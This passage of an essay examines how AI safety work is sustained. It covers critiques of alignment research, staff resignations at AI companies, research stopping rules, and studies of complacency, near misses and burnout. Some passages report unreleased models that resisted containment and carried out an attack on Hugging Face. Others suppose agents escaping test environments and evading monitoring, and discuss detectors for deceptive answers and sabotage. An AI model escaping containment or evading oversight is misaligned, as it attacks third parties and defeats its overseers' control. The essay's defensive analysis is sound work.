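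The third claim is that a society of well-behaved systems may still come to harm. A model might keep a small group of hackers from giving up on an unfamiliar target by explaining the software and helping them read its logs, without doing anything forbidden. Groups of AI agents can also behave worse than their members. Großmann cites Shen and colleagues, who found that teams of agents met business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that no such study began with agents known to be perfectly aligned.

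Großmann recommends making institutions more resilient instead of waiting for a solution. Developers would assess a model's likely effects on society during training and monitor the actual effects after release. If agents began flooding a public agency with applications, the developers and the agency would respond together. The people and companies that deploy agents would remain identifiable and accountable for what the agents do.

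The paper's title overstates its argument. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems are solvable, that alignment is an important way to control risk, and that research on it has value. A method can be useful without a guarantee. If a model is used 100 million times a day, cutting its failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would reduce daily failures from 10,000 to 100. He responds that rare failures can spread or build on one another, which matters a great deal if one of the remaining 100 could cause a catastrophe.

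He also recommends resilience work without comparing what an extra year of it would achieve with what an extra year of alignment research would. Nobody can show in advance that a more resilient society would survive a disaster that has never happened, so moving the money there does not remove the original difficulty. His case against delay is better, because a government should not postpone accountability rules or emergency planning just because a technical solution may arrive.

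### Effort, salaries and judgement

If safety work can do harm, people need to notice when theirs does. *A simple argument for trying less hard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that intense effort makes this harder. People working on long-term risks are unsure whether they do more good than harm, so they must watch for evidence that they are mistaken. Trying very hard makes them more likely to distort that evidence and leaves them less time to think about it. The post concludes that, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

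The post lists ways AI safety work could backfire. Campaigners may turn people against the cause, bad regulation may make matters worse, and safety research may speed up the technology or give a false sense of security. The post also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who thinks the chance that his work does more good than harm is barely above 50%, although he still considers AI safety a great cause.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on how close that chance is to 50%. Suppose each project does either one unit of good or one unit of harm, and a researcher picks a good one 51% of the time. Her average gain is 0.02 units per project. If she worked harder and finished 50% more projects, but the strain lowered her accuracy to 50.5%, she would gain only 0.015 units in the time it used to take her to gain 0.02. With the same increase in output, a researcher whose accuracy fell from 60% to 59.5% would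 gain 0.285 units instead of 0.2, so she should work harder.

The post gives no measurements of how far effort distorts judgement, and its author doubts several of the possible harms. A determined researcher can also have someone else question the work, much as courts can function with two committed advocates because neither decides the case.

Money can distort judgement as well. A research programme acquires staff who need salaries and who know more about the work than anyone reviewing it. If only specialists can tell whether the work is useful, the people best able to recommend closing it are those who would lose their jobs. People often defend uncertain research by saying that a programme is easier to stop than to restart, which is true of the equipment and skills but overlooks this conflict of interest. A funder who wants to keep the option of stopping has to arrange for it at the start,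 for example by promising researchers a year's pay if their honest report ends the project.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has changed course more than once. In 2017 it began a new set of technical projects. In late 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the projects had largely failed, and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them the institute's main effort. MIRI later campaigned for a worldwide halt to AI development. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which it calls stopping "the only reasonable response" until someone has solved alignment.

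This is evidence that an organisation can admit failure in work central to its identity. It is weaker evidence that technical safety research in general should stop, because MIRI's projects were mostly theoretical and other groups use different methods on models that did not exist when those projects began.

A campaign for a halt is also a long shot, and its supporters cannot show in advance that it will succeed. It needs agreement between rival governments, and a halt that covered only careful developers might leave the others ahead. MIRI's supporters, like a laboratory, need to say what would show that their effort was failing. Großmann also criticizes MIRI for treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all. If he is right that they can't, a halt meant to last until alignment is solved would have no end point. Its supporters would have to name a more modest condition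 for lifting it, and meeting even that would probably require technical research.

### Leaving and staying

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said that staff at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

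Coxon had worked on the initial training that gives models their general abilities, so he was quitting work on building the technology, not safety work. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared it would have to cut corners later if it came under pressure to race. The money he gave up is a reason to think he was sincere, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, considered some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative or outside his expertise in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

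Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), points out that the two differed about what to do. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei proposed to control the pace without halting training.

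Other staff had left earlier. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The Decoder quotes him on the constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week.

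There is a serious case for staying. A safety researcher who leaves no longer sees what her company is building and cannot object in its meetings. If she does useful work, the company may replace her with someone less able or less willing to complain. Hubinger and Marks could confirm what Coxon had said because they still worked there. Staff can also press for change together without resigning. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon himself suggested his colleagues use the moment "to call for different conditions".

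The argument that one's own company is the most responsible is weaker, since employees of every company can make it. If staff at five companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four groups are wrong. The argument also supports staying in a safety job more than staying in a job that makes models more powerful. A researcher who tells herself each year that she can leave next year can keep putting off the decision. She could instead write down what would make her resign, such as the company releasing a model over her team's formal objection, and give the list to a friend outside the company.

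By November the disagreement extended to whether to release new models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. These accounts show that people with access to the same systems disagree about whether to continue, although anonymous sources cannot establish how common each view is in companies with thousands of staff.

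One proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes during a test. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An employee who thinks release is the danger can reasonably keep working under such rules, but one who thinks training is the danger has a stronger reason to leave, or at least to move to work that does not speed up training.

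### Deciding beforehand what would count as failure

People judge their own projects more fairly if they choose the standard before they see the results. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested several ways to make people less likely to keep funding a losing choice. It helped to have them set a minimum target in advance and agree to change course if they missed it. It also helped to judge them on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out, presumably because they then had less to defend.

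Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed large trials that a US government institute had funded to test ways of treating or preventing heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, only two did. Better routine care may explain some of the drop, because it leaves less for a new treatment to improve. But the drop is so large that many of the earlier successes probably depended on researchers' freedom to choose an outcome afterwards.

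Forecasts of disaster need the same discipline. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that a credible forecast includes its assumptions and the observations that would change it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade could say what she expects to see in the next two years if she is right, such as models defeating a particular kind of monitoring. The results could not confirm the 10%, but they could show that she was wrong about how the danger would develop.

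Outside reviewers can then compare the record with the results. In many drug trials, an independent committee sees data that the investigators do not, and can recommend stopping early. A safety project could use two or three reviewers who neither share its budget nor work on a competing method. They also have to be willing to disappoint the team, so it helps if a funder appoints them.

### A stopping rule for the detector

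Suppose the researcher is back at the beginning of her four-year project, with a 5% chance that her approach will produce a working detector. Success would be worth as much as 100 years of the reliable monitoring work she could do instead. Without a stopping rule, the project's expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5 years of monitoring, compared with the four years of monitoring she could do in the same time.

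She plans eight small experiments for the first year. Each has a 40% chance of success if the approach will eventually work and a 10% chance if it is hopeless. A failure is therefore still 1.5 times as likely if the approach is hopeless (0.9 / 0.6), and a success is four times as likely if it will work (0.4 / 0.1). She assumes the experiments are independent.

After the first year, continuing will cost her three years of monitoring work for a chance at something worth 100, so she needs a credence of at least 3%. She can calculate in advance what each result would mean:

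| Successes in eight experiments | Her credence afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | Stop |
| 1 | 1.2% | Stop |
| 2 | 6.9% | Continue |
| 3 | 31% | Continue |

Her rule is to continue only if at least two experiments succeed. If the first seven all fail, she can stop without running the eighth.

The rule has about an 11% chance of abandoning an approach that works, and about a 19% chance of continuing with a hopeless one. Overall, she has a 78% chance of stopping after a year and getting three years back. Allowing for both kinds of error, the rule raises the project's expected value from 5 to about 6.8. It can also justify a project that would not otherwise be worth starting. If success were worth only 60, the full four years would have an expected value of 3, less than that of monitoring. With the rule, the expected value is about 5.

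A researcher has to define success before she begins. For example, a detector for deceptive answers might have to catch 80% of those given by a model that another team trained, with false alarms on no more than 1% of honest answers. If she thinks mislabelled data spoiled an experiment, a colleague who does not know the result should decide whether she may repeat it.

She also must not keep adding experiments until a second one succeeds, because even a hopeless approach would eventually pass. Two successes in sixteen experiments would leave her credence at about 0.3%, below the 3% threshold. If she has a good reason to run more than eight experiments, she should count every failure and compare her new credence with that threshold.

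The figures of 40% and 10% are guesses, and a reviewer may have better ones. If the researcher cannot give even rough figures, she can still write down a result that would surprise her if the approach were sound, and agree to pause and ask for an outside opinion if that result occurs.

### Having a Plan B

A stopping rule is easier to follow if there is something else to do. Sarah Paul, one of the philosophers who defended grit, warns in *Plan B* (2022) that too much optimism about a difficult goal is dangerous. A backup plan limits the damage. The researcher can commit fully to the detector for a year because, if it fails, she will move to the monitoring team rather than lose her job.

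Making a backup plan can also make people do worse at their original goal. In *How Backup Plans Can Harm Goal Performance*, Shin and Milkman (2016) offered people a reward for doing well at a task. Those they asked to think of other ways to get the same thing did worse, apparently because they wanted to succeed less. The tasks were short and depended mostly on effort, so the effect may be smaller in research, where people also need the confidence to report bad news.

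The researcher can reduce that drawback by making the plan before she starts and not revisiting it until the eighth experiment. In the first month she might ask the head of the monitoring team whether a position will be open in a year, and store her data in a format the team can use.

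## What wears commitment down and what keeps it up

The researcher can use her stopping rule to decide how to respond to bad results, but people also lose commitment without learning anything new about their work. An inspector who has found every valve sound for ten years may become complacent, decide that valves never fail, and start checking them carelessly. Her colleague may still think the valves are dangerous but become demoralised when managers ignore his reports, and do worse inspections because he feels he can't reduce the danger.

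Psychologists have studied complacency in many experiments, some with experts. The evidence on demoralisation among safety staff comes mostly from interviews and small surveys.

### Learning about rare dangers from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome at random. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for money.

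One choice resembles deciding whether to pay for a safety measure. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the 25 students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss. Of the 25 who learned by clicking, only 28% did.

Small samples explain much of this difference. The typical student clicked each button about seven times, and a loss with a 10% chance of occurring has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Students also relied more on their latest draws, which seldom included a rare event.

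Later experiments have repeated the finding, though the effect is usually smaller. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report a meta-analysis in which choices differed between the two ways of learning by an average of 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe, and by 7 points when both were risky. Critics have argued that the original result came mostly from unlucky sampling. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) cites several studies in which a gap remained after researchers removed that source of error. Safety staff have a problem either way, because a whole career may be too small a sample. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if a vaccine causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children, a doctor must give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one.

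The direction of this bias is less clear for AI safety researchers. They know of AI catastrophes only from descriptions, and people who learn about a rare event from a description tend to give it too much weight. But they also work every day with models that seldom do anything alarming. Hertwig and Wulff find that experience often outweighs description when people have both, so daily work may gradually make the danger seem smaller. Hertwig and Wulff add that this research offers no predictions for cases where people have neither experience of a risk nor known probabilities, and the worst AI risks come close to that.

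According to the same review, a warning has more influence before someone starts a task than after a run of safe experiences, so a company could show new staff its worst incidents in their first week. Fear after an accident also fades. Young drivers who had been in a severe collision drove more cautiously for about two months. Their risky driving rose again in the third month, though not to its old level.

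### Near misses that look like successes

Near misses are more common than disasters and could correct this bias, but people often draw the wrong lesson from them. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. Students and NASA staff in the research rated managers whose projects had escaped disaster by luck about the same as managers whose projects had succeeded without a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss makes people feel safer even though the statistical risk has not changed.

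Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. If an AI agent escapes from its test environment and a second barrier stops it, the company has learned that the second barrier can work. If the agent escapes but happens to find nothing worth attacking, the company has learned only that its first barrier failed. Both cases end without harm, so someone who looks only at the outcome will treat them alike.

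How people interpret a near miss also matters. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people took more risks after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur. Seeing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened can have the opposite effect. False alarms do not always make people complacent. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study that found no sign that Bertha had made people ignore warnings when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

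Managers may be able to help by stressing safety and the importance of the work. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA recorded near misses better, and made more use of them, in periods when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of its projects. Other things at NASA also changed over those periods, so the link may not be causal. In experiments, subtle reminders of accountability or a project's importance made business students and NASA managers more critical of near misses. Many other experiments with subtle reminders have failed to replicate, so putting up posters may do little.

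### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

Complacency can affect what people see as well as what they choose. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

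Some of these misses may happen because people used to pressing "no" press it by mistake. In a 2007 experiment by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, most of the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain what happens in hospitals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays showing cancer, and 50 showing none, to a screening clinic's ordinary work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

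Of the research on complacency, this finding applies most directly to AI companies, because the people tested were experts doing their real job. Staff who review AI transcripts for signs of sabotage are also searching for something very rare, and they may miss cases they could easily recognise. The finding applies less to a researcher designing a new detector, whose main task is not searching.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

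Groups can become complacent even when everyone sees the warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People observe something their design does not allow, judge it tolerable, and then treat it as ordinary.

Two rubber rings sealed each joint of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. Their tests suggested that the ring could survive much worse damage and that the second ring would hold if the first failed, so they classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. More flights damaged the rings, and each safe return made the next case easier to accept. When the damage was worse than any they had seen before, the engineers analysed it again and widened the range they considered normal.

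Vaughan argued that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's rules, and that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before. Many people had assumed instead that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. A conscientious person can therefore take part in such a series of decisions without losing motivation, and urging the managers to care more about safety would not have helped much.

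The engineers' last-minute warning about launching Challenger in cold weather was hard to prove because their data covered only flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred on both cool and warm days. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights with no damage and found that the rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger launched. People had overlooked the evidence in the uneventful flights because they paid those flights so little attention.

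Vaughan studied one organisation and knew that a disaster had followed. Engineers everywhere accept some anomalies, and the cases that turn out well are seldom written about. Her account is therefore better at explaining how standards slip than at predicting which slips will cause a disaster. One useful test is whether engineers understand why an anomaly did no harm or have only seen that it did none. If AI models keep getting past a company's access controls without doing harm, the company should not relax those controls until it can explain why no harm followed.

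### The prevention trap

Prevention can also decline because people are busy. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman studied improvement programmes at manufacturing companies for about a decade. Their 2001 article, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, explains why so many of those programmes faded even when they worked.

In their model, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, which includes its tools, skills and procedures. Capability wears away unless people spend time maintaining it. When output falls short of the target, managers can respond in two ways, each of which forms a feedback loop:

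- Working harder: staff spend more hours on urgent tasks, output rises at once, and the pressure eases.
- Working smarter: staff spend more hours on prevention and better tools, capability rises after a delay, and output follows.

A third loop connects the first two, because staff hours are limited. If staff take time from prevention for urgent tasks, capability falls. Output then drops further below the target, which creates more pressure to take time from prevention. The same loop can help a team, since higher capability leaves more time for prevention.

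Suppose each member of an AI company's incident team works 40 hours a week. She spends 32 hours handling incidents, at a rate of one an hour, and eight on prevention, which is just enough to maintain her capability. Her manager then moves all her time to incidents, and her capability falls by 5% a month.

| Month | Incidents handled a week, with prevention | Incidents handled a week, without prevention |
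|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 40 |
| 3 | 32 | 36 |
| 6 | 32 | 31 |
| 12 | 32 | 23 |

The change looks like a success for five months, and for ten months the total number of incidents she has handled stays slightly higher than it would have been otherwise. By then the manager may not connect the decline with the decision. Reversing the decision also lowers her output at first. If she returned to eight hours of prevention in month 13, she would handle about 17 incidents a week instead of 22 until her capability recovered.

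Repenning and Sterman add that when pressure raises output, managers tend to conclude wrongly that their staff had been slacking, and they apply more pressure the next time. Staff learn that the company praises people who rescue failing projects and overlooks those whose projects never needed rescuing. The trap can therefore make managers complacent and demoralise staff.

The model fits the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied closely, but it does not show how common the trap is. It also makes the trap look easier to escape than it is for catastrophic risks. The incident team's falling output eventually gives the manager a reason to change course, but a company that stops preparing for an unprecedented disaster may see no decline in anything it measures until the disaster happens.

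### Burnout among AI safety staff

On 22 September 2026, the Financial Times reported on stress among people who build AI and test its safety. Several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken leave or sought professional help for psychological difficulties, according to *Are We Making a Monster?*, Lee Won-ji's (2026) Korean summary of the report. Four people familiar with the matter blamed intensive rounds of testing before model releases and the unexpected speed at which the technology was improving and spreading.

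The best available figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, who runs a self-improvement website, described in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. His team surveyed people working on extinction risks, AI, animal welfare and related causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Many reported difficulties:

- 68% had trouble switching off from work
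- 59% had some experience of burnout
- 52% thought such difficulties had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness
- 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving

Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or depression. More than twice as many had trouble switching off as felt hopeless or depressed (29%), so the main problem may be overwork rather than despair about results.

These figures cannot show how common burnout is among AI safety staff. Even a random sample of this size could be off by 9 to 13 percentage points on the 45% figure, and this sample was not random. If 30% of the whole group had considered cutting back or leaving, and those people were twice as likely as others to respond, the survey would have found about 46%. People who had already left may not have heard about the survey.

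The survey also cannot separate the strain of thinking about catastrophe from the ordinary strains of ambitious work. In a 2020 survey of postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health problems related to their work. Many people in AI safety also have short contracts and uncertain prospects. The press report cannot settle the question either, because it covers too few people and reporters look for staff who are struggling.

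Personal accounts are better at suggesting causes. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study, several people who work on AI described "ethical fatigue" from raising concerns about fairness that their organisations did not value. One was tired of doing so "when every meeting ends with KPIs [performance targets] and deadlines". Women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when colleagues expected them to speak for everyone who was unlike the rest of the team. Being ignored demoralised these people, which is a problem an employer can fix. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 post, someone who spent a summer at a shared workspace for the field mentions a fair amount of burnout there and asks whether organisations that recruit people think enough about what happens to them afterwards.

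### Work that seems to come to nothing

Kant's argument for hope assumed that people lose their resolve when their efforts seem to make no difference. Experiments give this some support. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) paid students to assemble Lego figures, paying slightly less for each new one. Some students could see their finished figures accumulate on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each figure apart while they built the next. The first group built 10.6 figures on average before stopping, and the second built 7.2.

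In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner tested whether knowing the purpose of a task affects people's work. They paid about 2,500 online workers to mark objects in medical images. Workers who were told they were marking tumour cells to help researchers did more work than those who were told nothing about the purpose. A third group, who were told that nobody would keep their answers, did as much work as those told nothing, but less accurately.

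That drop in accuracy should worry a safety manager, because a demoralised team may still complete the usual number of inspections, and a manager who only counts them will see no change. However, the online task was short and dull, and the workers had no stake in it beyond their pay. An expert who chose her field may have stronger reasons to continue. But unlike the participants, she has to work without knowing for certain whether anyone will use what she produces.

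### Meeting the people who benefit

Showing people whom their work serves may help them stay motivated when it seems useless. Adam Grant and colleagues tested this in *Impact and the Art of Motivation Maintenance* (2007) with university callers who raised money for scholarships but rarely met recipients. Some callers talked briefly with a scholarship student. A month later, they were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money than before. Callers who only read a letter from the student, or had no contact at all, did not improve.

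The experiment involved only a few dozen callers in one office, and studies that small often exaggerate effects. But an independent experiment supports its finding. Nicola Bellé (2013) studied 90 nurses at an Italian public hospital who assembled surgical kits for medical staff in a former war zone. Nurses who met people who would benefit from the kits performed better.

Safety staff cannot meet the people their work saved, because nobody knows who they are. Another of Grant's studies (2008) suggests a substitute. Lifeguards at a recreation centre who read about rescues by other lifeguards signed up for over 40% more hours in the following month. Those who read about how other lifeguards had personally benefited from the job did not increase their hours. Like other people who work on prevention, lifeguards seldom rescue anyone. An AI safety team could hear from someone harmed by an earlier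 failure, or from the engineers who use its monitoring tools every day.

These studies measured effort on tasks that people already knew how to do well, such as phone fundraising, where more hours bring in more donations. Extra work on a detector that doesn't work prevents no harm, and contact with grateful users may even make a researcher less willing to admit that her tool has failed. Such contact is better suited to keeping up an established practice than to helping someone judge an uncertain project.

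### Goals within reach

A researcher who will not know for years whether she has succeeded can still set goals for this month. Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest through Proximal Self-Motivation*, worked with 40 children who were weak at arithmetic and disliked it. Each child had seven sessions to work through 42 pages of subtraction. Some aimed to finish six pages a session, some aimed to finish all 42 by the end, and the rest had no goal. The children with a goal for each session learned fastest, became more confident and later chose to do more subtraction when they were free to do something else. The distant goal had no detectable benefit.

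Children practising subtraction are very different from scientists, but tracking progress has been studied much more broadly. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues (2016) combined 138 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* Prompting people to monitor their progress improved their results by 0.4 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. It worked better when they recorded their progress or reported it publicly. Most experiments concerned personal goals such as losing weight or stopping smoking, where people know what progress looks like.

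The children also knew that six more pages brought them closer to the end, but a safety researcher has to guess which steps lead to her goal. If she aims to raise her detector's score on a standard test, she may succeed every month without making any real model safer. A goal such as running two of her eight planned experiments by March is less risky, because she can reach it whatever the results are. She can then take satisfaction in learning that the approach is hopeless, which would be harder if her goal were two successful experiments.

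### Does hope make people work harder?

Philosophers disagree about how hope motivates people. Most of the experiments that could help answer this question are about climate change, which is like AI safety in that most people can contribute only a little to solving it.

In *A Cautionary Note about Messages of Hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding had participants read either that the world had made progress in curbing carbon emissions or a more pessimistic account. Those who read the optimistic message were more hopeful than the others, but they also saw climate change as less dangerous, felt less distressed, and were less motivated to reduce emissions. Distress was more closely linked to motivation than hope was.

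The basis of people's hope may explain why other studies differ. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, surveyed Americans about their hopes and doubts. People whose hope rested on the belief that others could and would act were more likely to support climate policies and take political action. People who expected God or nature to solve the problem were less likely to do either. Among the doubts, worry that people were not doing enough was associated with more engagement, and the belief that nothing could be done with less. A survey cannot show whether these beliefs came before the engagement or after it, and people who are already active have more reason to believe that others are acting.

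In *Hopium or Empowering Hope?* (2023), Nathaniel Geiger, Timothy Dwyer and Janet Swim combined studies of hope and engagement with climate change. They found that hopeful people were on average more engaged, but that this depended on what they were hopeful about. Much of the research is correlational, so it does not show that making people more hopeful would make them do more.

In a much larger experiment, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. For one measure, participants could search through rows of numbers for particular digits, and the researchers paid to plant trees in return. None of the messages increased effort on this task. Gloomy news about the climate made people about 12% more willing to share information on social media but reduced their effort on the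 number task. The messages took time to read, which may have left people with less patience for the task.

That boring search resembles safety work more than an opinion about climate policy does, so its result deserves more weight here. It suggests that neither hopeful nor frightening messages do much to keep people at a tedious task. But all of these studies looked at members of the public over minutes or hours, so they don't show whether hope could help the researcher through a four-year project. They do give her a reason to base any hope on what she and her colleagues might do, because hoping that the problem will solve itself would give her a reason to stop.

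### Choosing a remedy

What helps a demoralised team can make a complacent one worse. News that incidents have fallen may encourage people who thought their work was useless, but it may also convince others that the danger has passed, as in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment. Vivid stories of near misses may make a complacent team more alert, but the staff in Greenberg's survey who already could not switch off from work would probably benefit more from time off.

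Managers can find out whether staff are complacent or demoralised by asking them, in an anonymous survey, how likely a serious failure is in the next year and how much their own work affects that likelihood. Complacent people will rate the likelihood low, and demoralised people will rate their own effect low. Either low rating may also be correct. If staff believe their work has no effect because managers never act on it, the managers should start acting on it before they try to raise morale.

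When managers share good news, they can be specific about its cause. Staff who hear only that there were no incidents this year may relax. If they hear that the night shift found three faults, any of which could have disabled the alarm, they learn that the danger is real and that their work reduces it.

Planting test cases may help with both problems. Airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real luggage. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 AI transcripts a month, and one contains a real attempt to evade monitoring. She may go months without finding anything. If colleagues plant 100 convincing examples and she finds 70, she has some visible results and learns that she misses about 30%.

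One planted case in a hundred is probably too few to make her more alert, since Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of tools when they appeared that rarely. At one in ten they missed 16%, but planting that many would add more than a tenth to her workload. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found a method that takes less work. People missed fewer rare targets in the main task after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback.

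Planted cases test only for dangers that someone has thought of. A reviewer who finds 95 of 100 fakes may become overconfident about real attempts that look nothing like them. Her colleagues can reduce this risk by asking people outside the team to invent new cases and by telling her what kinds of attack the test left out.

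## Whether company pledges and safety laws hold under pressure

Some dangers last for decades, but an individual's motivation to work on them can fade within months. Governments and companies try to sustain the work through public commitments, such as laws, inspections and published promises, but voters, legislators and executives can weaken these too.

### Voters and prevention

A politician who pays for flood defences may get no credit if the city stays dry. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested how American voters respond to disaster spending, using county records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning.

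Counties differ in many ways, and some elections go badly for the president's party everywhere. The study therefore compared each county with itself at other elections, after allowing for national swings. In simplified form, the equation was

vote share = county + year + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share,

where vote share is that of the president's party, and the damage and spending figures are logarithms of dollars per person plus one. In the fuller version of the model, b was 0.454, and c was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, so it could easily have been zero. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness gained it nothing detectable.

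The preparedness spending that voters ignored was a very good investment. A 1% increase, which cost about $6.7 million, was followed by 0.105% less damage in the next four-year election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49 million, or just over $7 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra assumed that discounting and wear would shrink the benefit by about a third each cycle, and put the total at about $15 per dollar. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

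The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next project might save less if governments fund the most urgent ones first. The figure also comes from a statistical comparison, so unmeasured differences between places could distort it. But even if the true value were a fifth of that, a dollar spent on preparedness would save $3.

Projects completed within one presidential term won no votes, and large projects did no better than small ones, which rules out long timelines and small size as explanations for the voters' indifference. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward prevention that reached them personally.

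Later research is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper arguing that legislators underestimate public support for prevention. WashU (2021), a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a study in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino attribute opposition to poor information about prevention's benefits. These findings are compatible with the election results, because a survey question draws attention to prevention, while voters at an election have to notice it for themselves.

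### Quiet years

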